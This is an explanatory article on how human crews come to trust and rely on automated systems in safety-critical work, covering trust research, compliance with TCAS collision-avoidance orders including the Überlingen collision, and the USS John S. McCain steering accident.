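# Trust and cooperation between human crews and automated systems in safety-critical work

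## What it means for a crew to trust an automated system

The crews of aircraft, ships and spacecraft share their work with automated systems, meaning machines that carry out, direct or advise on part of the crew's task. An autopilot holds an airliner on course, and a planning program suggests where to divert in bad weather. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence, but many do not. All of them fail occasionally. People have died when the systems failed, and also when crews ignored or switched off systems that were working. Researchers in human factors, a field between engineering and psychology, study how crews decide whether to rely on automation, and since the late 1980s much of their work has focused on trust.

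Most researchers quote the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will further one's aims when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable if the agent fails. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. A navigator who can verify every position the system gives has no need to trust it, and someone who loses nothing when it is wrong isn't trusting it with anything.

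Trust in this sense is an attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system or acting on its output, and compliance is the kind of reliance in which the crew follows an alert or instruction. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other researchers use "trust" for the intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which has caused much confusion. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, connect the two usages by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing their attitude towards the system against the perceived risk of doing without it. A pilot can think highly of a system and still judge that her own way is safer on a given day.

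In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways operators can misjudge automation: misuse, which is overreliance on it, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse, often after too many false alarms. A standard example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system until she ran aground. For disuse, Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers automate a function, and managers install it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. This category is useful because "misuse" and "disuse" both describe what the operator does, while the cause may lie with designers and managers.

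Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, trust barely changes even when capability changes greatly. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment. For example, a captain may rightly trust an autopilot to hold altitude in calm air but distrust it in severe icing. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

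### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust in a system into three kinds of information, which they call performance, process and purpose. For a program that proposes diversion airports, performance is how often its proposals have been sound and under what conditions. Process is how it chooses an airport, including which data it weighs, and whether that method suits the current problem. Purpose is why its designers built it and what range of situations they had in mind. If they assumed two working engines, a crew that has just lost one is using the program outside its purpose, however good its record. Because machines have no intentions of their own, as Lee and See stress, trusting a system's purpose means trusting its designers.

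Trust in an automated system can start as something like faith and only later draw on a record of performance, though one might expect the reverse. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See recount, operators read a description of what the automation was for. They began with faith in it and learned how predictable it was afterwards. Any crew with a new system, a manual and no experience of using it is in roughly the same position.

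Process matters because people can work around a fault they understand. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error, and people go on relying on a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand. This seems rational, since a compass that always reads four degrees high is still usable.

A system's worst behaviour affects a crew's trust more than its average behaviour does. If a system starts out unreliable and then improves, crews trust it less than its later record justifies. This is partly because a crew that distrusts a system leaves it off, and so gets no evidence that it has improved. High trust can also reinforce itself, since people watch a highly trusted system less and so may miss its occasional faults.

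### Why reliance comes apart from trust

Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on an automated system. Lee and See give the example of an operator who may trust a system and intend to use it but not have time to set it up. A heavy workload can also lead people to rely on a system. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, people who monitored an automated task while doing other tasks by hand missed many of the automation's failures, but people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. The researchers found the same with experienced pilots.

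Confidence in one's own skill matters about as much as confidence in the machine. People take manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and lean towards the automation when their self-confidence is low. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes US Army-sponsored experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. A computer aid gave its own answer only after they had given theirs. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of the experiments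 explained that they trusted themselves more. Others gave a reason unrelated to the aid's accuracy, writing that a reward ought to depend on their own work.

Rules can also require crews to use automation. Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as voluntarily switching automation on or off, but much of its use in safety-critical work is not voluntary. A wiki summary of their paper, *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, mentions that before a train collision, a railway policy denied manual control in bad weather. A driver under such a policy relies on the automatic controls whatever he thinks of them.

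Misuse and disuse have causes besides badly calibrated trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three causes. Operators may fail to notice that they have a choice between automatic and manual control, misjudge what each option is worth, or knowingly take the worse one. Better calibration would mainly help with the misjudgement.

### How researchers measure trust

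*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures of trust in use. The most cited questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation (Jian and colleagues, 2000). Respondents rate its twelve statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and others concern distrust, such as whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. Researchers either reverse the distrust ratings and compute one score, or score trust and distrust separately. Kohn and colleagues found that home-made scales are even more common, and that these are often a single question such as "to what degree do you trust this system?"

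The twelve-item checklist takes a while to fill in, so people usually complete it after a block of work or at the end. The result is a single score for a period in which the system may have been excellent for nineteen minutes and wrong for one, though a crew would care most about the minute it was wrong. Many questionnaires also mix questions about attitude with questions about intention, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out. A pilot on approach can't reasonably be asked to fill in a form, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) judges self-report too intrusive for applied settings.

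Researchers can instead observe what the crew does. They count how often the crew accepts recommendations, overrides the system, or checks its output against other information, and they measure how long the crew hesitates. These measures don't interrupt anyone, but the same act can come from different attitudes. A captain may accept a proposed diversion because she trusts the program, because she had already chosen that airport, or because she is too busy to question it. She may check the system's output because she doubts it or because the procedure requires it. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that use can stand in for trust only when the researcher has controlled for outside factors such as workload.

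People's answers to a trust questionnaire may not predict how they use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes. Automation was available for every task, with a reliability of either 70 or 90 percent. After each trial the aviators filled in Jian's trust checklist. Their scores predicted neither how long they left the automation on nor whether they accepted its prompts. The busier they felt, the more often they accepted the prompts. They used the 70 percent version about as much as the 90 percent version.

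The study on its own would not settle much, because seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link, five minutes is not long to notice a difference in reliability, and nobody's life is at risk in a simulator, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition was mostly missing. But Patton and Wickens's review of the wider literature, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), points the same way. It found that the average correlation across people between trust and dependence on automation (their word for the behaviour) was quite low. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Individual studies vary, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps.

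Accident investigators usually have recordings of what the crew did, but no questionnaire about whether the crew trusted the system. When a crew followed a faulty system into danger, readers of the report can be certain that the crew relied on it, but they can only infer that the crew trusted it, and that inference is sometimes poor.

### Counting misuse and disuse

Suppose a system gives a crew 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. The crew rejects 30, of which 25 are right and 5 wrong, so it makes 25 errors of disuse. It accepts the other 70, including 5 wrong ones, so it also makes 5 errors of misuse. That is 30 errors, compared with 10 if the crew had accepted every recommendation.

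(This assumes that rejecting a right recommendation always leaves the crew worse off and that rejecting a wrong one always saves it. Real crews sometimes reject good advice and do something equally good.)

Accepting everything is three times better only if both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose one error of disuse does 1 unit of harm and one error of misuse does *m* units. The total harm is then 25 + 5*m* for the selective crew and 10*m* for the crew that accepts everything. These are equal at *m* = 5, and above that the selective crew does better despite making more errors. Above *m* = 13, even the selective crew is too trusting, and rejecting everything does the least harm, at 90 units.

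| Policy | Misuse | Disuse | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if misuse is 10 times worse | Cost if misuse is 20 times worse | Cost if disuse is 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Reject 30, as above | 5 | 25 | 30 | 75 | 125 | 255 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 900 |

Whether it is worse for a crew to wrongly refuse or wrongly accept a system's advice depends on the job. If the system proposes fuel-saving shortcuts near high ground, a needless refusal wastes some fuel, while a wrong acceptance may destroy the aircraft. If the system warns of an imminent collision, wrongly refusing is the deadly mistake.

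Matching trust to average reliability isn't enough. A crew that knows the system is right 90 percent of the time might accept 90 of every 100 recommendations, picked at random. On average, it would accept 9 wrong ones and reject 9 right ones, for 18 errors, almost twice the 10 it would make by accepting everything. This crew lacks resolution, the ability to tell bad recommendations from good ones. The crew in the earlier example had a little resolution, since its 30 rejections caught 5 wrong recommendations and 30 random rejections would have caught only 3 on average.

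Counts and rates can also lead to opposite conclusions. The crew's main problem is disuse by count, with 25 errors against 5, but misuse by rate, since the crew accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 28 percent of the right ones. In a version of the soldier experiment where students saw the aid's verdict before answering, they erred on 27 percent of the trials where the aid was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues, who report rates, interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. With an aid that is right nine times in ten, the same rates would produce more errors of disuse than of misuse.

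This whole assessment of the crew relies on hindsight. Lee and See acknowledge that relying on an imperfect system can be the right policy even though it will sometimes lead to bad outcomes. A crew that had no way to spot the 5 wrong recommendations made no error of judgement in accepting them.

### Advice, orders and control

The meaning of accepting or rejecting a system also depends on how much the system leaves to the crew. Some systems advise, as when the planning program proposes an airport. The crew can compare the proposal with the raw data and reject it without special effort. Here trust has time to work in the way Lee and See describe, and a crew can learn how good the advice is even while rejecting it.

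Other systems issue commands, such as a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb immediately and leaves them seconds to comply or refuse. Lee and See cite evidence that people may comply with a command when they would not act on the same content presented as information. The crew has little time to check the command, so it mostly has to decide beforehand how far to trust the system, through training and the rules about who must obey what.

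A third group of systems takes control and moves the aircraft or ship itself, in some designs only if the crew has not vetoed the action within a set time. A crew can reject such a system by physically overriding it while it is acting or by switching it off in advance. A crew that switches it off loses the chance to see how it behaves, because crews can judge this kind of automation only while it is in use. Some researchers argue that the automation should have final authority in the most time-critical situations, because a person who fully intends to rely on it may still be too slow to engage it.

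## Airline crews and collision-avoidance orders

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The United States made it compulsory in airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and European states did the same from 2000. Air traffic controllers have the main job of keeping aircraft apart, and TCAS is a backup for when that fails. Because it works independently of the controllers, its orders can contradict theirs, and the crew then has a few seconds to decide which to follow.

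### How TCAS produces an order

Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describe the system in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). It works roughly like this:

1. The TCAS unit sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its bearing from a directional antenna. It covers up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.
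2. Every second, it projects the flight paths forward and calculates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest together.
3. If they are going to pass too close in height and the time left drops below a threshold (48 seconds at cruising altitudes), a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic". This is a traffic advisory. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
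4. At 35 seconds the unit issues a resolution advisory, or RA, which is the actual order. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The orders are always vertical. TCAS assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, at a gentle acceleration of about a quarter of *g*, and reach 1,500 feet per minute.
5. The unit keeps recalculating. It can strengthen the order to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it or reverse it, and it calls "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

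Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same altitude, and 35 seconds before they would collide, one is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Each crew reacts after 5 seconds and takes about 3 more to reach 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. By the time they meet, each has climbed or descended about 710 feet, so they pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the gap is about 710 feet. If that crew does the opposite of its order, both aircraft move in the same direction at the same rate and the gap is zero.

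A crew that ignores a collision-avoidance order reduces the other aircraft's protection as well as its own. The airline association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL make this point to pilots in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020).

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was on its way to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their screens and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

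Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS called "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The pilot flying pushed the nose down just as TCAS called "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing.

The Tupolev's copilot, sitting behind the pilots with no official duty on this flight, said, "It says 'climb'". The captain, who was there as an instructor, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, the captain acknowledged it, and the nose went down again. The controller added that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, which is to the right, but it was on their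 left. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS called for a faster climb, and the copilot spoke up again.

The Boeing's captain had meanwhile switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the TCAS order to descend and started down. TCAS then ordered a faster descent, and he complied. His crew reported a "TCAS descent" 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller didn't hear it. By then the two aircraft were at almost the same altitude and descending at nearly the same rate. Both had a version of TCAS that can reverse an order, but neither unit did. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

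The BFU judged that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly to TCAS, but descending took them into the Tupolev's path. If they had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them.

The cockpit recording isn't good evidence that the Tupolev's crew distrusted TCAS. They had already begun to carry out the controller's order when the conflicting TCAS order arrived, and their rules didn't make clear which order took priority. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a visual lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere, the operating instructions prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow its orders even when they contradicted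 a controller's clearance. International procedures left the captain free to use his best judgement.

The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's continued descent against the TCAS order. It listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the underlying causes. The two crews had also trained differently. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS and, according to the airline, they had never had a TCAS alert in flight. The Boeing's captain had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator a week before the collision.

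IATA and EUROCONTROL now explicitly tell crews to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A crew that decides not to follow an advisory must still not manoeuvre against it, unless a more critical warning, such as a stall or ground-proximity warning, requires that. Giving TCAS priority over the controller makes sense because the two aircraft's TCAS units have coordinated their advisories, while the controller may not know that there are any. The Zurich controller did not know, and although TCAS could in principle have sent its advisories to the ground automatically, nobody had activated that link yet.

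The rule hasn't prevented every repeat. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article in the online aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, describes a near miss over Switzerland in June 2011. The crew of a small business jet had a TCAS order to climb but followed a controller's clearance to descend, against their company's procedures. They passed an Airbus with 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Both pilots were managers at their airline, and investigators could not explain their actions.

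### How often crews follow the orders

The largest set of figures here comes from EUROCONTROL. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 12 months of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first orders that lasted at least 8 seconds. They excluded 144 that only limited the aircraft's vertical speed, because the radar messages didn't include the limit, and graded the rest in two ways.

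The strict method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time after the order with the speed the order required. The more lenient Method B allows the pilot 5 seconds to react, then checks whether the vertical speed is changing fast enough in the right direction. It also has a separate category for crews who made no measurable response.

| Response | Strict, at 8 s | Strict, at 12 s | Lenient, at 8 s | Lenient, at 12 s |
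|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Under the strict 8-second limit, crews followed just over a third of orders and flew the opposite way on another third, though much of that opposite flying is probably an artefact of the limit. The international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend "alarming" in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*.

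To see why, suppose a pilot in level flight is ordered to descend and responds exactly as the designers assume. She takes 5 seconds to react, then accelerates downward at a quarter of *g*, or about 8 feet per second squared. She reaches the required 25 feet per second 3.1 seconds later, 8.1 seconds after the order, so at the 8-second mark she is still slightly too slow.

The problem is much bigger for an aircraft that is already climbing or descending. Suppose TCAS orders a crew to level off while they are climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, which is about the average speed Michalski and Drozdowski give when they explain the apparently opposite responses to such orders. A textbook response takes 5 seconds to begin and about 4.3 more to level off, so after 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at roughly 650 feet per minute. The strict method can count that crew as flying the opposite way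 even though they are responding correctly. The share of apparently opposite responses to these orders fell from 42 percent at 8 seconds to 22 percent at 12 and 14 percent at 16, as one would expect if many of the crews were just late. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overcounts opposite responses, but think that confirming this would require data recorded on board the aircraft.

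Even under the lenient method, 45 percent of responses were incorrect. Crews correctly followed about 63 percent of orders to level off, but only 31 percent of orders to climb or descend. The worst results came from aircraft in level flight, where no earlier climb or descent could excuse a slow response. Of the 38 such crews ordered to climb or descend, two followed the order properly and 24 did nothing measurable. Of the 35 crews who hadn't responded to a climb order after 8 seconds, 22 still had the order at 12 seconds, and none of those 22 had begun to comply.

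Crews who followed climb and descend orders seem to have passed the other aircraft with more vertical separation. Under the lenient grading, the average vertical gap for descend orders was 393 feet when crews followed the order, 336 feet when they responded weakly, and 250 feet when they didn't respond. In the one case where a crew did the opposite, the gap was 69 feet. For climb orders, the average was 625 feet when crews followed and 297 feet when they didn't respond. The closest pass was 24 feet. Each average is based on between one and seventeen encounters, so the exact numbers mean little, though their order is as expected. The comparison also covers only encounters with a vertical gap under 1,000 feet, so it leaves out any crew that opened a wider gap by complying.

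Orders to level off show no such pattern. In most of those encounters the aircraft were due to pass 1,000 feet apart anyway.

### Why crews don't follow them

Michalski and Drozdowski didn't study pilots' motives, so low compliance in their data is not a measure of distrust. Pilots may accept an order completely and still maneuver too gently, or respond slowly because it surprised them.

A EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots asked why orders were not followed. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that, of the pilots who had received any order in the previous five years, 15 percent had been involved in an event where one was not followed. EUROCONTROL's poster publicising the survey, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, instead gives 15 percent as the share of orders not followed. Since some pilots had received several orders, that share was probably nearer 11 percent.

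Both figures are far below the 45 percent from the lenient radar grading. The survey was voluntary and relied on memory, which may explain part of the gap. The gap probably also exists because pilots report the orders they decided against, while radar also picks up the ones they flew badly. If so, many of the crews in the radar data believed they were complying.

The most common reason in the survey, given for 45 percent of the orders not followed, was that the crew had the other aircraft in sight. These crews resemble the students in section 1 who preferred their own answers to a more accurate aid, except that a pilot looking out of the window has information that TCAS lacks. Under the rules, seeing the other aircraft still doesn't justify ignoring an order. IFATCA warns that the aircraft the crew sees may not be the one that triggered the order. The other crew is also acting on an order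 that depends on both crews cooperating. In November 2011 a Finnair crew kept descending against an order to climb, with the other aircraft in sight the whole time. The other crew had followed an order to descend, which TCAS then had to reverse to a climb.

Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude as well as low. Other aircraft are harder to see at high altitude, so visual contact can't be the whole explanation. Pilots commonly assume that crews disregard orders mainly at low altitude, and nearly half of the orders not followed in the survey came below 3,000 feet.

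The survey's analysts thought that about 38 percent of the refusals might have been legitimate, because the aircraft was near the ground, another alert had priority, the order was false, or it ended before anyone could respond.

Unnecessary orders are another possible influence. About 65 percent of the orders in the radar data were to level off, and many of these arise when an aircraft climbs fast towards its assigned altitude while another is cruising 1,000 feet above that. TCAS takes no account of clearances or the pilots' intentions, so it projects the climb onwards and predicts a collision. The climbing crew knows it is about to level off and can see that the danger isn't real. Airbus calls these "nuisance" advisories, although the system is working as designed.

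Crews followed level-off orders better than any other common type, though one might expect crews who get many such orders to take them less seriously. This is weak evidence about their trust, because they were about to level off anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a widespread belief that pilots often put off responding until they reach their assigned altitude. On radar, a crew that does this can look like one that obeyed slowly.

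### Letting the autopilot fly the order

The standard procedure requires pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the order by hand, which most of them rarely do. Airbus has developed a function that leaves the autopilot connected. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) explains that the traffic advisory arms the function and the resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then brings the aircraft to the required vertical speed plus a margin of 200 feet per minute, and steers it back towards the selected altitude once the conflict is over. It starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* on SKYbrary. The crew can take over and fly by hand at any time.

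A pilot who freezes or hesitates under the standard procedure disobeys the order. With the Airbus function, that pilot complies unless they deliberately act against it. The function also removes the weak and excessive responses that made up over a third of the lenient results, but it can't help a crew that is sure it should do something else.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft, which have a function that lets the autopilot follow TCAS orders. Crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of the cases where TCAS issued an order. Airbus takes this as proof that crews have confidence in the function. It shows that they rely on it but may not show confidence, because leaving the autopilot on is the easiest course in a startling event that lasts about half a minute. IFATCA also recommends leaving it on, provided that the pilots monitor the manoeuvre closely. In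 September 2021 only about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function active, although many of the others already had the necessary equipment. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European research programme SESAR, proposes extending the function to all aircraft with TCAS because pilots often don't respond as the system expects.

A second Airbus function prevents the unnecessary orders. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the vertical speed early, so that the collision-avoidance system does not order the crew to level off. Crews can do the same by hand by slowing their climb for the last 1,000 feet, but they have to remember to.

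More recent compliance figures should come from aircraft recorders, which don't have the radar's four-second gaps. IATA now recommends that airlines grade crews' responses with Method B, and it planned to add the measure in 2025 to the dashboard where participating airlines pool their flight data.

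## The John S. McCain and a Black Hawk: crews that set automation aside

A ship's captain can decide months ahead how much of an automated system to use, while airline pilots have only seconds to obey or ignore a collision-avoidance order. The captain of the US destroyer John S. McCain preferred a mode with less automation, which lacked a safeguard against accidental loss of the steering controls. On 21 August 2017 the ship turned in front of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision.

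### The ship's controls

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which Northrop Grumman developed for the Navy. It combines radar data with digital maps and puts the propeller controls on touch screens, although the helmsman still has a wheel. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the Navy wanted to save money on crew. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors, but with IBNS as few as three could navigate the ship.

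Sailors can control the ship from several stations. The helm and the lee helm are side by side on the bridge. One sailor at the helm can handle both steering and speed, or the captain can split the work so that the helmsman steers and the lee helmsman sets the speed. Another steering station, called aft steering, is at the back of the ship.

The steering normally runs in computer-assisted manual mode, where a person at each station has to press a button to transfer control from one to the other. Backup manual mode removes some of the automated functions, along with this two-person rule. The software automatically offers the steering to the other stations, and any of them can take it without the agreement of whoever is steering. This makes sense in battle, because if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere need to take over without waiting for a response.

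The helm and aft steering each also have a large red button, officially called the emergency-override-to-manual button. Pressing it transfers steering control to that station.

The ship has two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. When the throttles are "ganged", moving one moves both.

### How the crew lost track of the steering

At 5:19 a.m. the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC at 18 knots in the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest waterways in the world. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that his helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman had enlisted that February and had steered the ship by himself only six times. Sanchez ordered the crew to split the work. They meant to move both throttles to the lee helm and leave steering at the helm.

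| Time | Steering | Port throttle | Starboard throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | Helm | Helm | Helm |
| About 5:20 | Helm | Lee helm | Helm |
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Helm |
| Soon afterwards | Lee helm | Lee helm | Lee helm, no longer ganged |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| Seconds later | Helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |

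Control of the steering shifted while the supervising sailor was halfway through transferring the throttles. He and the two sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have shifted it, and the Navy never established what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering by accident. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* lists this conclusion among the agency's 27 findings.

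The helmsman of the John S. McCain turned the wheel, got no response, and called out a loss of steering. Nothing had broken; the lee helmsman next to him had control of the steering without knowing it. Both screens showed which station had control, but in a small box of green text not much larger than ordinary print.

Before the transfer, the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current, according to Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*. The rudders then went to zero, and the ship began turning slowly to the left.

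Sanchez ordered the speed down to 10 knots. The lee helmsman controlled both throttles by then, but the transfer had unlinked them, and he slowed only the port one. The port shaft fell to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard shaft stayed at 87, so the ship turned left much faster. Its course changed by more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds. No one noticed for over a minute that the throttles were mismatched, although investigators on a similar destroyer could read the shaft displays from almost anywhere on the bridge.

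The emergency procedure for a loss of steering starts with the red button. The NTSB found that pressing it straight away at the ship's control console would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, gives two reasons why nobody did. The helmsman thought the button would send control of the steering to the back of the ship. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, skipped that step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual mode. It had been in that mode, but the NTSB found that the mode changed to computer-assisted when control of the steering moved (quoted in Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*).

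The officers then told aft steering to take over. It did, but a sailor on the bridge pressed the red button there, thinking this would help, and took the steering back. (Professional Mariner says that nobody ever pressed the bridge's button.) During one of these transfers of control, the rudder swung hard left because the controls at aft steering were already set to 33 degrees left.

The tanker hit the McCain's port side at 5:23:58, 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. Twelve sailors were in the sleeping compartment that flooded first, and two got out. Another 48 sailors were injured. The captain's standing orders required the McCain's crew to radio nearby ships that they had lost steering, but they never did.

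### Why the ship was in backup mode

Miller and colleagues say that Sanchez had lost faith in the system. By March 2017 his engineers were calling it "unstable". In August it raised alerts 63 times, about three a day, mostly about steering. The technicians usually dealt with faults by rebooting. Another false alarm came at about 4:35 on the morning of the collision, and within a minute Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup mode.

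In the NTSB's account, the choice of backup mode seems more like habit. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) quotes the relevant passage. Crew members remembered "several minor faults" in the preceding days, none of which had caused a loss of steering, and Sanchez did not cite them as a reason for his choice. He told investigators that backup mode gave a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the control console, and that the crew was more comfortable with it. He said captains of other ships also preferred it in certain situations. The written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal one, but backup mode was the McCain's usual setting and was common on similar ships.

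Both accounts may be partly right. Sanchez told investigators that the crew had been comfortable in backup mode since the sea trials that followed installation, so his preference predates most of the alerts. He and two other captains had also agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He would probably have used backup mode in the Singapore Strait even after a month without alerts, though three alerts a day would not have encouraged him to try the other mode.

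He rejected a layer of automation within IBNS but kept using the rest. His crew still worked the throttles on its touch screens, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to give the system a full check.

### Was the distrust to blame?

There is a strong case that distrust contributed to the John S. McCain accident, to the extent that it explains why the crew chose backup mode. In computer-assisted mode, one person couldn't have transferred the steering alone, and the NTSB found that backup mode contributed to the accident for this reason. Most of what went wrong afterwards followed from the accidental transfer. If the helmsman had kept the steering, no emergency would have interrupted the throttle transfer, and the captain would have had no reason to order a sudden reduction in speed. Even with mismatched throttles, the helmsman could have used the rudder to counter the turn.

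It is hard to blame the captain, because he apparently didn't know what he would lose by using backup mode. Miller and colleagues report that neither he nor the Navy clearly understood the danger, and that the manual on board was three years out of date. Navy investigators later wrote that nobody had "clearly communicated" the system's known vulnerabilities to the ships using it. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations in either mode.

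Training was poor too. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the crew to use IBNS had himself received between half an hour and an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman and the supervising sailor were on loan from a cruiser with different controls, and Sanchez had signed the supervisor's qualification card on the day he came aboard. The qualification did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of steering or thrust. The U.S. Navy found that no one on the bridge team, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console when steering fails. The 14 people on the bridge were also tired. They had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman had not slept that night.

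The crew also had some reason to distrust the system. It had crashed while combining radar images with data from the navigation computer. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 couldn't reproduce the error, but they told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". One component malfunctioned if it had to track more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some. The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman maintained that the system had played no major role.

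It was reasonable to distrust IBNS, but backup mode was a poor answer to its faults. The crew had complained about false alerts and crashes, but by using backup mode they gave up, among other things, the two-person transfer, which wasn't the problem. Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust that attaches to particular functions, applies here, although the designers had made it hard to act on. To get more direct steering, a captain had to accept a mode in which any station could take over the steering.

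The false alarms may also have misdirected the crew's attention. When the ship started to turn, the captain and his second in command both concentrated on the steering, which had often given trouble, and overlooked the throttles. A crew used to fewer false alarms might have asked sooner whether another station had control.

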